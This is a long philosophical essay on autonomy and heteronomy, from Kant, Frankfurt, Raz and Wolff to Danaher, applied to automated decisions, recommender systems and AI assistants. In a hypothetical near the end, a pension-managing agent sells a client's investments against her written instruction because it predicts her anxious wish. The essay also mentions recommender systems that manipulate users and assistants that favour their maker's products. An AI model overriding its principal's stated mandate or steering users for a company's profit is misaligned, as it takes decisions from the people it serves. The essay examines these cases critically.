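# Autonomy versus heteronomy as a framework for judging automated decision-making

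## What do autonomy and heteronomy mean?

Autonomy is self-government, which means judging and acting on reasons and values that are in a relevant sense one's own. Heteronomy is government by something other than oneself. Both words come from Greek, where *nomos* means law, *autos* self and *heteros* other. For most of its history, "autonomy" described cities and nations free of foreign rule. Immanuel Kant brought it into ethics, along with its opposite, in the eighteenth century. In the twentieth, Cornelius Castoriadis applied both words to whole societies again. People now also use the two concepts to judge software that makes decisions about people, recommends things to them, advises them or acts on their behalf. Prunkl points out in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI systems?* that respect for autonomy comes first among the four principles that a European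 Commission expert group set out for artificial intelligence in 2019, and second in the Montreal Declaration of 2017.

A complaint about autonomy differs from a complaint about error or bias. Suppose a bank's software predicted perfectly who would repay a loan and treated every group of applicants alike. An applicant might still object that a machine should not have made the decision, or that she had no way to argue with it. Whether her objection has force depends on what self-government is, and philosophers disagree about that.

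### Kant: the will as a law to itself

Kant's predecessor Jean-Jacques Rousseau never used the word "autonomy", but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy: Normative* notes that he defined moral freedom as "obedience to the law one has prescribed to oneself". Kant developed the full theory in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). It starts from the maxim, the principle on which a person actually acts. A maxim reflects that person's circumstances, wishes and often ignorance, whereas a law holds for every rational being. Kant's test for a maxim, which he calls the categorical imperative, is whether the person acting on it could at the same time will it as a law for everyone.

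One of Kant's examples is a man who needs money and knows he could never repay a loan, but also knows that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to repay by a fixed date. His maxim is to borrow whenever he thinks he is short of money and promise to pay it back, though he knows he never will. Suppose that everyone in need acted on this maxim, as if by a law of nature. Nobody would believe such promises any more, so the man could not get his money by making one. He therefore cannot will both his maxim and its universality. The contradiction is in what he wills, because he needs everyone else to keep up a practice from which he exempts himself. It would remain even if the economy could manage without credit.

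Suppose a man decides not to lie. He could be acting on either of two principles. "I ought not to lie, if I want to keep my good name" gives him a reason only as long as he cares about his reputation, so Kant calls it a hypothetical command. "I ought not to lie, even if no disgrace would follow" is categorical, because it has no condition. Following the hypothetical command is heteronomy, because what the man must do depends on something outside his will, the reputation he wants. If he follows the categorical command, he is bound only by a rule that he could himself lay down for everyone. This is autonomy, the property through which the will is "a law to itself". Philosophers now call it moral autonomy, to distinguish it from the later and looser idea described below.

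Kant thought this distinction explained why all earlier moral philosophy had failed. His predecessors saw that duty binds people to laws, but they looked for the source of those laws in happiness, a moral sense, an ideal of perfection or the will of God. He argued that people need some further interest, such as hope of reward or fear, to obey a law that comes from outside their own will, and that the law no longer binds them once that interest is gone. Obeying such a law can therefore be prudent, but it cannot be a duty.

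Kant counts principles based on happiness as heteronomous, along with those based on God. For him, a principle of following one's own inclinations is just as heteronomous as a principle of obeying a priest, because an inclination is an "alien impulse" that reaches the will through a person's nature. This is as true of kind inclinations as of greedy ones. Kant wants people to promote the happiness of others because a maxim of ignoring it could not hold as a universal law, whether or not they care about that happiness. By his standard, a device that gave people exactly what they felt like having would therefore not make them any more self-governing.

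Strictly, Kant applied the two words to wills and principles. Scholars dispute whether they also fit single actions, as McCarty (2016) explains in *About the Groundwork*. Christine Korsgaard, a prominent modern Kantian, thinks they do. On her view, someone who pays taxes to escape a penalty acts heteronomously, while someone who pays because it is right acts autonomously. Thomas Hill objects that Kant never used the words this way, and that doing so makes people seem to lack autonomy whenever they do wrong or satisfy an innocent desire. McCarty sides with Hill. Henry Sidgwick had worried that if acting autonomously is acting freely, then acting on desire is acting unfreely, and nobody would be to blame for a wrong done out of desire. Hill's reading avoids this problem. Many Kant scholars answer Sidgwick differently, by treating autonomy as a capacity that people keep even when they fail to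 use it. The looser usage has become the common one, though phrases like "a heteronomous choice" come more from Kant's readers than from Kant himself.

### Minority and its guardians

*What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), a short essay Kant wrote a year before the *Groundwork* came out, describes a more everyday failure of self-government. Kant calls it minority, after the legal status of a child with a guardian. Minority is the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. It is self-imposed when the person has enough understanding and lacks only the resolve to use it.

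Kant thinks laziness and cowardice keep most people dependent on the guidance of others. Dependence is comfortable: a book can think for them, a pastor can act as their conscience, and a physician can prescribe their diet. "I have no need to think, if only I can pay." Other people gladly become their guardians. In Kant's metaphor, the guardians keep them in leading-strings, the straps adults once used to hold toddlers upright, and warn them that walking alone is dangerous. Kant says the danger is not great, and that people would learn after a few falls. But people who have never tried grow fond of the strings, and a few examples of failure deter most of them from trying.

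The reader, the parishioner and the patient defer willingly, and they may well end up with sound beliefs, decent conduct and a healthy diet, but they have given up forming their own judgements. This can be called cognitive heteronomy. Kant is less consistent in explaining its cause than in describing it. He calls minority self-imposed, which blames the ward, but he also describes guardians who make sure the ward never takes a step. Both can be true of the same person, but they call for different remedies. The ward needs courage in the first case and different guardians, or none, in the second.

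The essay accepts that people must sometimes follow orders. Kant distinguishes the public use of reason, in which a person addresses the reading public as a scholar, from its private use, in which a person carries out the duties of a post. An officer on duty must obey, and a citizen must pay taxes. A pastor must preach the doctrine of the church that employs him, unless he thinks it contradicts the heart of religion, in which case he should resign. All of them must remain free to publish their criticisms. A person can therefore follow someone else's direction and still think for himself, as long as he can continue to question it publicly.

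Kant also limits what people may sign away. He imagines a church council that swears itself to an unalterable creed to secure permanent guardianship over its members. He argues that such a contract is void even if parliaments and treaties confirm it. His test for any law is whether a people could impose it on itself, and no generation could forbid later ones to correct its mistakes. An individual may postpone enlightenment for a while, but renouncing it altogether, for oneself or one's descendants, violates the rights of man.

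### From moral to personal autonomy

McCarty asks why self-governing individuals should all give themselves the same law, when self-governing nations do not all adopt the same constitution. He finds that Kant can answer only with some heavy metaphysics, in which all persons belong to a single moral community outside time. Most later philosophers have dropped both the metaphysics and the universal law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry, *Autonomy*, traces the change through the Romantics, who prized passion and individuality, to John Stuart Mill, who held that a person whose desires are not his own has no more character than a steam engine. This change led to the idea of personal autonomy, which means running one's own life by values one holds as one's own, whatever those values are. Most people now use "autonomy" in this sense, and the British philosopher Onora O'Neill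 regards the change as a loss.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes personal autonomy from freedom. Freedom concerns whether people can act as they want, while autonomy concerns whether their wants are their own. It is hard to say what makes a want someone's own. For Kant, only wants that come from reason qualify. Philosophers who did not accept his answer needed another way to distinguish desires that belong to a person from those that merely occur in them.

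Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin developed the standard model of autonomy in the 1970s. People have desires, such as the desire for a cigarette, and second-order preferences about those desires, such as wanting not to want the cigarette. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. On this model, a person acts autonomously when a second-order volition endorses the desire she acts on.

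Frankfurt's best-known case is an addict who hates his addiction. He wants the drug but does not want to act on that desire, and when he does, he is in a sense a bystander to his own action. Frankfurt contrasts him with a being he calls a wanton, which may be clever at getting what it desires but has no view about which desires should move it. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a university teaching page, defines persons as necessarily having second-order volitions, which wantons lack. Frankfurt's account was originally a theory of free will. Other writers adopted it as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Dworkin later required only the capacity to ask whether one identifies with a desire, because most people have traits they do not approve of, such as a quick temper, that are still their own.

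In later accounts of autonomy, unlike in Kant's, a taste for jazz or a longing for a quiet life can be a source of self-government, provided that the person endorses it.

A hypnotist could plant a second-order volition in someone. The person would then endorse their desires just as Frankfurt requires, but few people would call the result self-government. Frankfurt's account also faces a regress. If a second-order volition needs a third-order volition to make it the person's own, the series never ends. If it needs none, it is unclear why it has authority over the desires below it. Frankfurt answered that the series stops at a decisive commitment, one that a person makes without reservation and sees no reason to reopen. This is a fairly good reply to the charge that the stopping point is arbitrary, but it doesn't answer the first objection, because the hypnotist could implant the lack of reservation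 too.

John Christman's answer was to consider how a person came to hold her values. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) accordingly separates structural theories such as Frankfurt's from a procedural family that includes Christman's. His mature account, which Rubel, Castro and Pham set out in detail in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (2021), has two conditions, competence and authenticity. Competence is the set of abilities that self-government needs: a person must have some basic values and commitments, be able to form effective intentions based on them, and be able to reflect on them critically. Authenticity requires that the values be her own. They meet Christman's test if she would not feel alienated from them after reflecting on them over a long period, in varied conditions, with a view of how she came by them and with nothing distorting her thinking. She would feel alienated if she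 could no longer fit them into an acceptable story of her own life.

For Christman, a desire can be autonomous even though other people influenced it, as they influence everyone's desires. Suppose a woman from a family of doctors wants to study medicine and knows that her parents pushed her towards it. Her ambition is autonomous if she could look squarely at that pressure and still recognise the ambition as hers. A brainwashed convert's creed fails this test if seeing the brainwashing clearly would estrange him from it. The test is harder to apply to a pianist who loves playing but deplores the cruelty by which her teachers made her love it. A defender of the theory has to decide whether her resentment of the method makes the desire less autonomous.

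Frankfurt's and Christman's theories are both procedural in the broad sense, because they concern how a person holds her values and put no limit on what those values may be. A case from Rubel and colleagues illustrates what critics think is wrong with this approach. An employer finds one employee so useful in her current job that it keeps promoting equally qualified colleagues instead. After a while she decides that management jobs are unattractive, with their long hours and unfamiliar people. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, one formed by adjusting to the options available. She is competent and endorses the preference, and might still endorse it after much reflection, even though she formed it because her employer passed her over for its own convenience.

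Substantive accounts add a requirement that a person could fail to meet. Some require that others not constrain her too much while she forms her desires and plans. Marina Oshana looks to a person's social conditions and range of options, and relational accounts more generally treat a person's ties to others as part of autonomy itself. Another version, which Reath (1998) describes in *Autonomy, ethical*, requires that a person be able to revise her values in the light of objectively reasonable ones. Each of these requirements makes a theory less neutral about how people should live. If a woman freely decides, after long thought, to enter a strict convent and live under the command of others, a theory that denies her autonomy on that ground begins to look like disapproval of convents. Freyenhagen, in *Autonomy's Substance*, thinks the contrast between procedural and substantive accounts is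 confused. He argues that every theory of autonomy brings some values with it, and that what matters in a liberal society is whether reasonable people could accept them. For practical purposes, Rubel and colleagues keep both a procedural and a social component because the two mostly support the same moral and legal claims. That seems sensible except in cases like the passed-over employee's, where the two components give different answers.

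### Capacity, exercise and right

The word "autonomy" also covers several things that a person can have or lack separately. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, distinguished the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a right. A hostage, for example, has the capacity but cannot exercise it. The threshold for having the capacity is low, and most adults meet it. People have the right because they have the capacity. The right requires others to recognise them as able to run their own lives and to leave certain decisions to them. A doctor who operates without asking infringes this right, even if the operation does not damage the patient's capacity. An infringement may still be justified.

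A person can also lack autonomy on a local or a global scale. Rubel and colleagues describe Ali, who runs her life much as she pleases but lacks autonomy locally because her employer ignores her requests for different work. Bari, by contrast, has a lot of freedom in how she cooks, cares for relatives and obeys her husband, but no say in whether to do so. She lacks autonomy globally, so adding small choices to her day would not help her much.

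Autonomy is different from feeling in control. The hypnotist's victim may feel in charge, and the employee who has talked herself out of promotion may be content, while a nervous passenger can feel helpless in an aeroplane that she freely chose to board. A questionnaire that asks people whether they feel in control of a product measures something real and perhaps important, but the answers do not show whether they are governing themselves.

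### Three relations between a person and a system

An automated decision system is software whose output makes, or largely settles, a decision about someone. One example is a bank's software that turns down a loan application. The applicant does not operate the software and may not know that it exists. The rejection reduces her options but does not change her values. Prunkl counts this as a possible loss of what she calls agency, the effective capacity to make choices and take charge of important parts of one's life.

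A video site that lines up the next clip has a different relation to its user because it is a recommender system, which selects or ranks options for people by predicting how they will respond. The viewer still chooses, so the danger is more to authenticity. Prunkl writes that such a system can manipulate people into staying longer than they would approve of if they had the opportunity to reflect critically. They resemble Frankfurt's addict, but in a milder form. A chatbot that someone consults about a job offer also acts as a recommender, as long as that person makes the decision.

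When software reorders groceries for its owner, the owner is delegating, which means handing a decision to another person or system while keeping the right to take it back. In Prunkl's example, Sarah is unusually busy, so she asks her friend John to do her shopping and tells him to choose what he wants. She has hardly given up her autonomy, since she handed over the task voluntarily and knew what she was doing. Almost the same reasoning applies if software takes John's place.

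One product can have all three relations to the same customer. For example, a banking app may refuse her an overdraft, suggest a savings account, and move fifty pounds into it every month.

### "Autonomous" machines

Engineers call a system autonomous when it operates without human control, and sometimes when it learns from experience. Because the same word is applied to people, some writers have assumed that people must lose whatever autonomy machines gain. Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls warned in 2019 that the growth of artificial autonomy might undermine human autonomy, and an earlier paper on driverless vehicles described a transfer from one to the other. Prunkl replies that the two have little in common beyond the name. Human autonomy involves forming beliefs and values, and normally consciousness. Societies treat it as a fundamental value, whereas a machine's independence from supervision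 is valuable only when it is useful for some task.

She accepts that such machines can damage people's autonomy, but claims that the damage comes mainly from how people design and use them, not from their running unsupervised. The loan case supports her claim. If the bank made a clerk press a button to confirm each refusal, its software would be less autonomous in the engineer's sense, but the applicant would have no more options than before.

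A delivery robot that finds its own way to an address is autonomous in the engineer's sense but closer to heteronomous in Kant's. Its makers and customers set the end it pursues, so its law comes from outside. Prunkl leaves open whether a machine might one day have autonomy in the human sense. Calling a car autonomous doesn't depend on the answer, because it means only that the car drives without a driver.

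## When is leaving a decision to someone else a loss of self-government?

Sarah asks her friend John to do her shopping and ends up with groceries he chose. Most people would say she is still running her own life. Kant thought that a patient who lets his physician choose his diet has stopped using his own understanding, yet he and Sarah both chose freely whom to follow. Following someone else's decision looks heteronomous, but choosing to follow it can be one's own act, and it is not obvious which should count for more.

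### Wolff's case against obedience

The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff gives the strictest answer in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy* (1970). He defines authority as the right to give commands that others have a duty to obey. A thief with a gun can force his victim to hand over a wallet, but he has no right to it and so has no authority. A friend with a good argument has no authority either, because anyone who accepts the argument is acting on its merits. For Wolff, obedience means doing what someone says because he says it.

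For Wolff, autonomy is taking full responsibility for one's actions, which includes gathering knowledge, examining one's motives, predicting results and making the final decision about what one ought to do. An autonomous person may take advice, as long as he works out for himself whether it is good. Wolff contrasts a mathematician, who learns from colleagues by checking their proofs, with someone who learns about a distant country by believing an explorer. He holds that autonomous people learn about their duties only in the way the mathematician learns.

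The argument starts from the premise that everyone with free will and reason has a continuing obligation to be autonomous. A person who obeys a command just because it is a command has not decided for himself whether the act is right. So nobody can have a duty to obey the law simply because it is the law, and no state can have the authority that states claim. This applies even to a wise and just government, which would have no more right to obedience than a bad one.

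In Wolff's view, people can follow orders without acknowledging anyone's authority. Passengers on a sinking ship may do what the captain says because confusion over the lifeboats would be harmful. They would have the same reason to follow a fellow passenger who had started giving orders, if everyone else was following him, so the captain's rank plays no part in their reasoning.

The doctor is a harder case for Wolff. He thinks a patient who commits himself to whatever treatment a doctor prescribes forfeits autonomy, though only over his health, and that this is reasonable. He even wonders whether it is ever reasonable not to do so in a world of technical expertise. This concession weakens his argument. If people may reasonably forfeit autonomy to someone who knows more about medicine, then the obligation to be autonomous is not absolute, and a state that knew more about air safety might have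 a similar claim on them. Wolff could reply that a patient who walks out does the doctor no wrong, whereas a state claims a right to obedience. That is true, but it shows that his argument combines two complaints, that somebody claims a right to command a person and that the person has stopped judging for herself. Only the second applies to most software, because nobody thinks people have a duty to obey a route planner.

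### Raz's reply: authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz began to publish his answer to Wolff a few years later. In *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, Owens quotes Raz's remark that authority "removes the decision from one person to another". Raz thought this could be justified when the second person's decision helps the first do what she ought to do anyway. Gur (2024) points out in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* that Raz accepts Wolff's premise that autonomy is morally important, but argues that authority is compatible with it. Raz argued only that legitimate authority is possible, and he was sceptical of a general duty to obey the law.

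Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out the parts of Raz's theory. Its central claim, the normal justification thesis, is that an authority is legitimate only if people would conform better to the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The authority should base its directives mainly on those same reasons. The independence condition also requires that, on the matter in question, conforming to reason is more important than deciding for oneself.

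Raz also holds that a legitimate directive is a pre-emptive reason. It replaces the considerations that the authority was supposed to weigh, rather than being weighed alongside them. He compares it to a court's verdict. Once the judge has heard both sides and ruled, the parties can't reopen the case by repeating their arguments. A directive is therefore both a reason to act and a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Whether it defeats a reason depends on whether that reason falls within its scope, not on how weighty the reason is.

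Placani's example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member wants the club to run well and has no strong views about the toys. The board can judge better than she can how to manage a marina, so she does better by following its rule than by working out her own. Deciding whether to allow the toys is not an important exercise of her autonomy, so the independence condition holds too. That condition would be much less likely to hold if the board chose its members' spouses, even if it chose well.

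On this view, someone who defers to a better judge still acts on her own judgement, because she has judged that deferring is the best way to do what she has reason to do. Gur argues that even if this reply succeeds, the tension remains, because one aspect of the person's autonomy gives way to another. Gur seems right, since a patient who uses her own judgement to choose a surgeon still suspends it during the operation. Raz has shown that this exchange can be a good one, but the patient does give up one aspect of her autonomy in making it.

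Stephen Darwall objects instead, in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), that the normal justification thesis offers reasons of the wrong kind. Suppose a man's neighbour understands investments far better than he does. He may be foolish to ignore her, but she has no right to order him to sell his shares, and he does not wrong her by keeping them. This objection is powerful against Raz's theory of the right to rule but weaker against what he says about deference, because the man can still ask whether following his neighbour would be a way of governing himself.

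Placani doubts that people can know when Raz's conditions hold. A person may have reason to act as if an authority were legitimate without having grounds to believe that it is. She may be unable to compare the value of getting a decision right with the value of making it herself. And what reason requires is sometimes too vague for anyone to tell whether she has come closer to it. A saver can compare two funds after ten years, but someone who took one of two jobs on an adviser's recommendation will never find out how the other would have gone.

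### The arithmetic of deference

The case for deferring to an adviser can be strong. Suppose an adviser gets 80 per cent of a series of yes-or-no choices right, while her client would get 65 per cent right alone. Suppose their errors are independent, so that one is no more likely to be wrong when the other is. In 100 choices, both are right in 52 (0.80 × 0.65 × 100) and both are wrong in 7 (0.20 × 0.35 × 100). They disagree in the other 41, of which the adviser is right in 28 and the client in 13. A client who always follows the adviser therefore makes 80 correct decisions, 15 more than one who always follows their own judgement.

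The figures also help explain why Raz wanted directives to replace a person's own weighing of the reasons. A client who hears the advice, reconsiders, and follows her own view whenever it still seems stronger may override the adviser in most of the 41 disagreements, even though she is wrong in about two thirds of them.

She can do better than always deferring, however, if she can tell her good hunches from her bad ones. Suppose she overrides the adviser in only 10 of the 41 disagreements and is right in 7 of those. She gains 7 correct decisions and loses 3, for a total of 84. If she picked the 10 at random, she would expect to be right in about 3 and to finish with 76. Overriding improves her total only if she is right more than half the time when she does it. The best possible total is 93, because both of them are wrong in the other 7 cases.

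If the client's and adviser's errors are not independent, always overriding still adds a net 15 mistakes, but the possible gain from overriding selectively changes. Suppose the client is right only when the adviser is also right. They then disagree in only 15 cases, the adviser is right in all of them, and every override is a mistake. A client who learned everything she knows from the same sources as her adviser may be close to this position.

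The calculation counts every decision equally, though the 28 cases might be choices of restaurant and one of the 13 a choice of house. It assumes that the 80 and the 65 are known, but for many personal decisions nobody has measured them or could say what a correct answer would be. It also treats the client's 65 as fixed, although people who stop making a kind of decision may get worse at it. Finally, it puts no value on deciding for oneself. Someone who cares about choosing her own books may reasonably accept 15 more disappointing ones in every 100, and the calculation can't determine how many would be too many.

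The most serious omission is who set up the arrangement. The client makes 80 correct decisions whether she chose the adviser, her employer forced the adviser on her, or she doesn't know that anyone is advising her. So accuracy doesn't show that anyone delegated the decisions, though it is a reason to delegate them.

### Assistants, and deciding what to delegate

John Danaher, an Irish legal scholar, has applied another part of Raz's work to software assistants. Raz holds that an autonomous life requires enough rationality to plan, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, Danaher finds little threat to rationality. Users often can't tell why an assistant recommends something, and a person who always follows its single recommendation without understanding it may be choosing less than rationally. But she can usually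 understand her own reasons for relying on the assistant. He thinks a serious problem arises only when deferring becomes so automatic that she no longer has those reasons in mind.

Assistants can improve a person's options as well as narrow them. For example, they can sort ten million films that nobody could choose well among in random order. But Danaher (2019) observes in *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life* that Google Maps highlights one route so strongly that a driver may in effect have only one option. He worries most about independence because, unlike a hammer, an assistant "would not be entirely ours; it would be theirs as well", since the company that makes it continues to monitor and change it after the user adopts it.

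Danaher became more worried between these two works. In the earlier one, he thought software that constantly adjusts a person's choices to her past behaviour differed from ordinary nudging only in degree. By 2019 he thought its speed and scale might overwhelm people's natural resistance to interference. He still thought users were not helpless. They can accept help when the goal is important and the options are bewildering, and refuse it when they would give up some independence for something they could easily have managed alone.

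Floridi and Cowls proposed a similar general rule, which they call meta-autonomy. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, quote their view that people should "retain the power to decide which decisions to take". People may hand over a decision when they have good enough reason, such as better results, and can in principle take it back. The rule fits Sarah's arrangement with John well. It is less useful for decisions that people don't notice. A driver who has never thought about whether she prefers quiet roads has not decided to leave that to her route planner, even though the planner's route settles it every morning.

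Laitinen and Sahlgren divide autonomy into several dimensions. A person needs the capacity for self-determination, which gives other people duties to respect and support her. She has full autonomy only if they do so, she respects herself, and she exercises the capacity. She also needs outside resources, such as money, information and a culture that offers worthwhile options, but these are preconditions of autonomy, not parts of it. On this model, a person can have everyone's respect and the ability and resources to govern herself, and still live heteronomously because she never uses them.

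Cognitive heteronomy can produce such a life. Coercion and deception also threaten autonomy, but in cognitive heteronomy the person goes along gladly, as Kant's patient does. Laitinen and Sahlgren distinguish whether someone is deferring in a non-autonomous way from whether deferring is wearing away her capacity to run her life. In their view, delegation does not compromise her autonomy if it is deliberate and consensual and frees her for things she cares about more.

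Taken literally, the term "cognitive heteronomy" would also cover Sarah, who willingly defers to John about groceries, but she doesn't lose her self-government because the decision is minor. Laitinen and Sahlgren borrow an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who thought that a ban on someone's religion is a serious matter, while a red light hardly affects people's autonomy, though it also stops them from doing what they want. By the same reasoning, a person can leave her groceries to someone else without much thought, but not her faith. This reasoning brings Laitinen and Sahlgren close to Raz's independence condition.

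### Can a machine be an authority?

Some philosophers would say that a person cannot defer to a machine's authority because it has none. Wolff thought that authority belongs to persons. *The Nature of Authority*, a recent general theory, likewise holds that authoritative instructions come from personal and rationally competent beings. If so, a route planner's output is evidence about the traffic, and a driver who follows it is not obeying it, just as someone who puts on a coat after checking a thermometer is not obeying the thermometer.

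*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) considers how Raz's conditions for being able to claim authority bear on generative AI. Two practical conditions are that the claimant can communicate directives to the people concerned, and that those people can identify what it has directed without weighing the reasons again themselves. A chatbot can communicate, and its instructions are often clear enough. In law, however, an authority's status always depends on a rule of a particular legal system that confers the power, and a chatbot's fluency does not supply that rule. The paper also distinguishes practical authority, which gives people reasons to act, from epistemic authority, which gives them reasons to believe. A program that reliably recognises skin cancer might have epistemic authority about whether a mole is cancerous. If a tax office treats a program's assessments as binding, the office still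 holds the practical authority.

Raz's account also assumes that people can judge how well an authority performs. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a vastly more capable AI threatens this condition. The danger is real, but it depends on whether people can check the results. A chess player who can't follow an engine's reasoning can still count its wins, so she can know that its advice is worth taking. She has no such check on a system that recommends an economic policy whose effects will take forty years to appear, or that tells her what sort of life to want. A good record is also not always enough. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that decisions without comprehensible justifications look arbitrary even when they are correct. People can waive explanations when they choose a system for themselves, as patients often do with doctors, but they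 have much more reason to insist on explanations when someone else has imposed the decision.

Even if software is only an instrument, it may serve someone other than the person using it. If a bank programs an assistant to favour the bank's own products, a customer who follows its suggestions is deferring to the bank.

### Five conditions for autonomous delegation

These arguments suggest five conditions under which handing over a decision leaves a person's self-government intact. Each is specific enough to check.

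The delegation should be informed, meaning that the person can say which decision she has handed over, roughly how well the system makes it, and who profits from it. It should also be uncoerced, meaning that she could have refused without serious loss. Danaher gives the example of insurers that offer better terms to drivers who accept monitoring. As more drivers accept, insurers may start to treat refusal as a sign of risk and charge for it.

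A person who leaves a decision to someone else should be able to take it back, though not necessarily instantly. Danaher used one program to block other, distracting programs while he was writing, and the block would have been useless if he could have lifted it on a whim. He had a second-order preference not to act on his wish to browse, and the program enforced it. He still governed himself because he set the terms and got the decision back at the end.

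A system that decides for someone should be faithful to her values. It helps to know whether it acts on preferences she has stated or on preferences it predicts from her behaviour, a distinction Danaher takes from the legal scholar Michal Gal. Stated preferences are more likely to match what she wants on reflection. One way to check the system's faithfulness is to show her a sample of its choices, with the alternatives and the reasons, and see how many she would endorse.

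Lastly, the arrangement should preserve her capacity to decide. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* objects most strongly to technology that replaces human judgement, because people learn to deliberate only by deliberating. Its example of autopilot shows that the loss may be partial, since pilots still know how to fly but now use their judgement to supervise rather than steer. Some skills also don't need protecting. Danaher is happy to let his bank's software track his spending, a task he disliked and did badly, and he now saves more. A person therefore most needs to keep the ability to notice when the delegation has gone wrong and to make some other arrangement.

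The conditions should be stricter for more important decisions. They also don't replace Raz's independence condition. A woman could let a program choose her husband, knowing exactly how it works and entitled to overrule it, and still have done better to decide for herself.

A commuter who uses a navigation app meets most of the conditions. She knows that it picks her route, and she can ignore it at any junction. Nobody makes her use it, unlike a delivery driver whose employer requires it. The app is faithful to her if she wants the fastest route, and she can check its predicted arrival time against the clock. She probably doesn't know whether the company ever sends some drivers a slower way to relieve congestion, which is a small gap in her information. Her sense of direction may also suffer. According to Danaher, how much such a loss matters depends on how important the task is in her life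 and how likely she is to need the skill when the tool fails, so it should concern a mountain guide more than a commuter.

An agent that manages a pension is a harder case. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026) summarises work on assistants that plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user. Suppose a woman of thirty-five asks one to run her pension until she retires. The normal justification thesis probably supports deferring to the agent, since few people invest well. But she won't see the final result for thirty years, and she can learn little about the agent's skill from one year's returns. If her employer enrolled her automatically instead, she may never have made a choice. She can dismiss the agent, perhaps after paying exit charges, but she can't recover the years of growth that a bad strategy cost her.

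Fidelity is the hardest condition for the agent to meet. She might have told it to avoid arms manufacturers and not to sell when markets fall. If it also learns from her behaviour, it may notice that she checks her balance anxiously during a crash, predict that she wants to sell, and sell. It would then be following her first-order desire over her considered instruction. The provider may also earn more from some funds than from others. To deal with these problems, she needs a written mandate that predictions cannot override, a yearly comparison with a cheap index fund, and a way to leave without a heavy penalty, but she doesn't need to become an investor. Her delegation could then be as much an act of self-government as Sarah's. The agent might not be governing her savings on her behalf without these safeguards, even if it earned her more money than she would have earned alone.

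### Selling oneself into slavery

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a contract by which a man sells himself as a slave, the extreme case of delegation, should be void even if he agrees to it voluntarily. The reason for not interfering with people's choices about their own lives is respect for their liberty. A man who sells himself gives up all future use of that liberty, so respect for it can't be a reason to enforce the contract.

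To make Mill's case harder, suppose that the man understands the contract perfectly and is under no pressure to sign. His master is kind, shares his values, and gives him regular practice in making decisions, though the master may overrule any of them. The delegation is then informed, uncoerced and faithful, and it preserves his capacity, but he can't revoke it. If he has still lost his self-government, as nearly everyone would say, then revocability is necessary even when the other four conditions are met. It matters because those conditions can stop holding. The man's values may change, or a crueller heir may inherit him, and he could respond only if he had the power to withdraw.

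Rousseau claimed that a man cannot become a slave even by his own choice. Wolff thinks this is true if it means that slaves remain morally responsible for what they do, but false if it means that people can't voluntarily enter a life of mindless obedience. The choice to enter such a life may be entirely their own, but that doesn't mean they govern themselves afterwards. Similarly, an autonomous decision to delegate something does not make everything that follows autonomous.

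The results of a delegated decision may be permanent without any loss of self-government, provided that the person can still decide what happens next. People often make irrevocable decisions, such as having children, agreeing to surgery, or buying an annuity that pays a fixed income for life. The annuity commits one pot of money and leaves its owner free to decide about everything else, whereas the slave has handed over every future decision for good. How much irrevocability a person can accept without losing self-government depends on how many later decisions it covers and for how long.

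No software company asks its customers to sign such a contract. A more realistic danger is that someone makes many small delegations, each easy to revoke, and finds that she can't get out of all of them together. Danaher calls this "micro-domination", a term from Tom O'Shea's writing about disabled people whose carers can decide when they get up, eat and go out. Each decision is too minor to take to court, but together they shape a person's whole life. Danaher's example of how hard it can be to opt out is Janet Vertesi, an expert on big data who tried to hide her pregnancy from online marketers by keeping it off social media and not using credit cards for anything connected with it. She was not obliged to share the information, but her efforts to withhold it got her behaviour flagged as potentially criminal.

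## Is a person's autonomy violated when a system decides about them?

A system does not necessarily violate people's autonomy by deciding about them, even when someone else chose the system. A defendant awaiting sentence has not delegated the decision, and neither has a teacher whose employer rates her with a formula or a tenant whose landlord buys an automated background check.

An automated decision does not violate a person's autonomy merely because it comes from outside. Judges and bank managers are external authorities too. If it were wrong in itself for someone else to decide about a person, replacing the software with a judge would not help, and courts and banks could hardly operate. Even Kant accepted that citizens must pay the taxes imposed on them. Anyone who thinks automated decisions violate autonomy has to find something else wrong with them.

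### The reasonable endorsement test

Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), look for the fault in the principles behind a decision. They start from people's capacity to decide what matters in their lives, and give two reasons for respecting it in others. The first comes from Korsgaard: if a teacher thinks her career matters because she chose it, she treats her capacity to set ends as a source of value, and she has no grounds for denying that everyone else's is too. The second, which a utilitarian such as Mill could accept, is that people usually know best how to pursue what they value, and pursuing it is an important part of living well.

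Respect can't mean letting everyone do as they please, because people's plans conflict. Rubel and colleagues therefore draw on two American philosophers. John Rawls held that reasonable people abide by fair terms of cooperation as long as others do too. T. M. Scanlon held that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Rubel and colleagues combine these ideas in their test of reasonable endorsement, which says that an action is permissible only if it would be allowed by principles that everyone subject to it could reasonably endorse. People can endorse a principle because it fits their own values or because they see it as a fair term of cooperation.

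Whether a decision violates a person's autonomy depends on whether they could accept it, even if they do not. A burglar may hate the law that sends him to prison and still be able to see it as fair, since he wants the same law to protect his own home. This is why a human judge can decide a case without violating anyone's autonomy, and the same might be true of a program.

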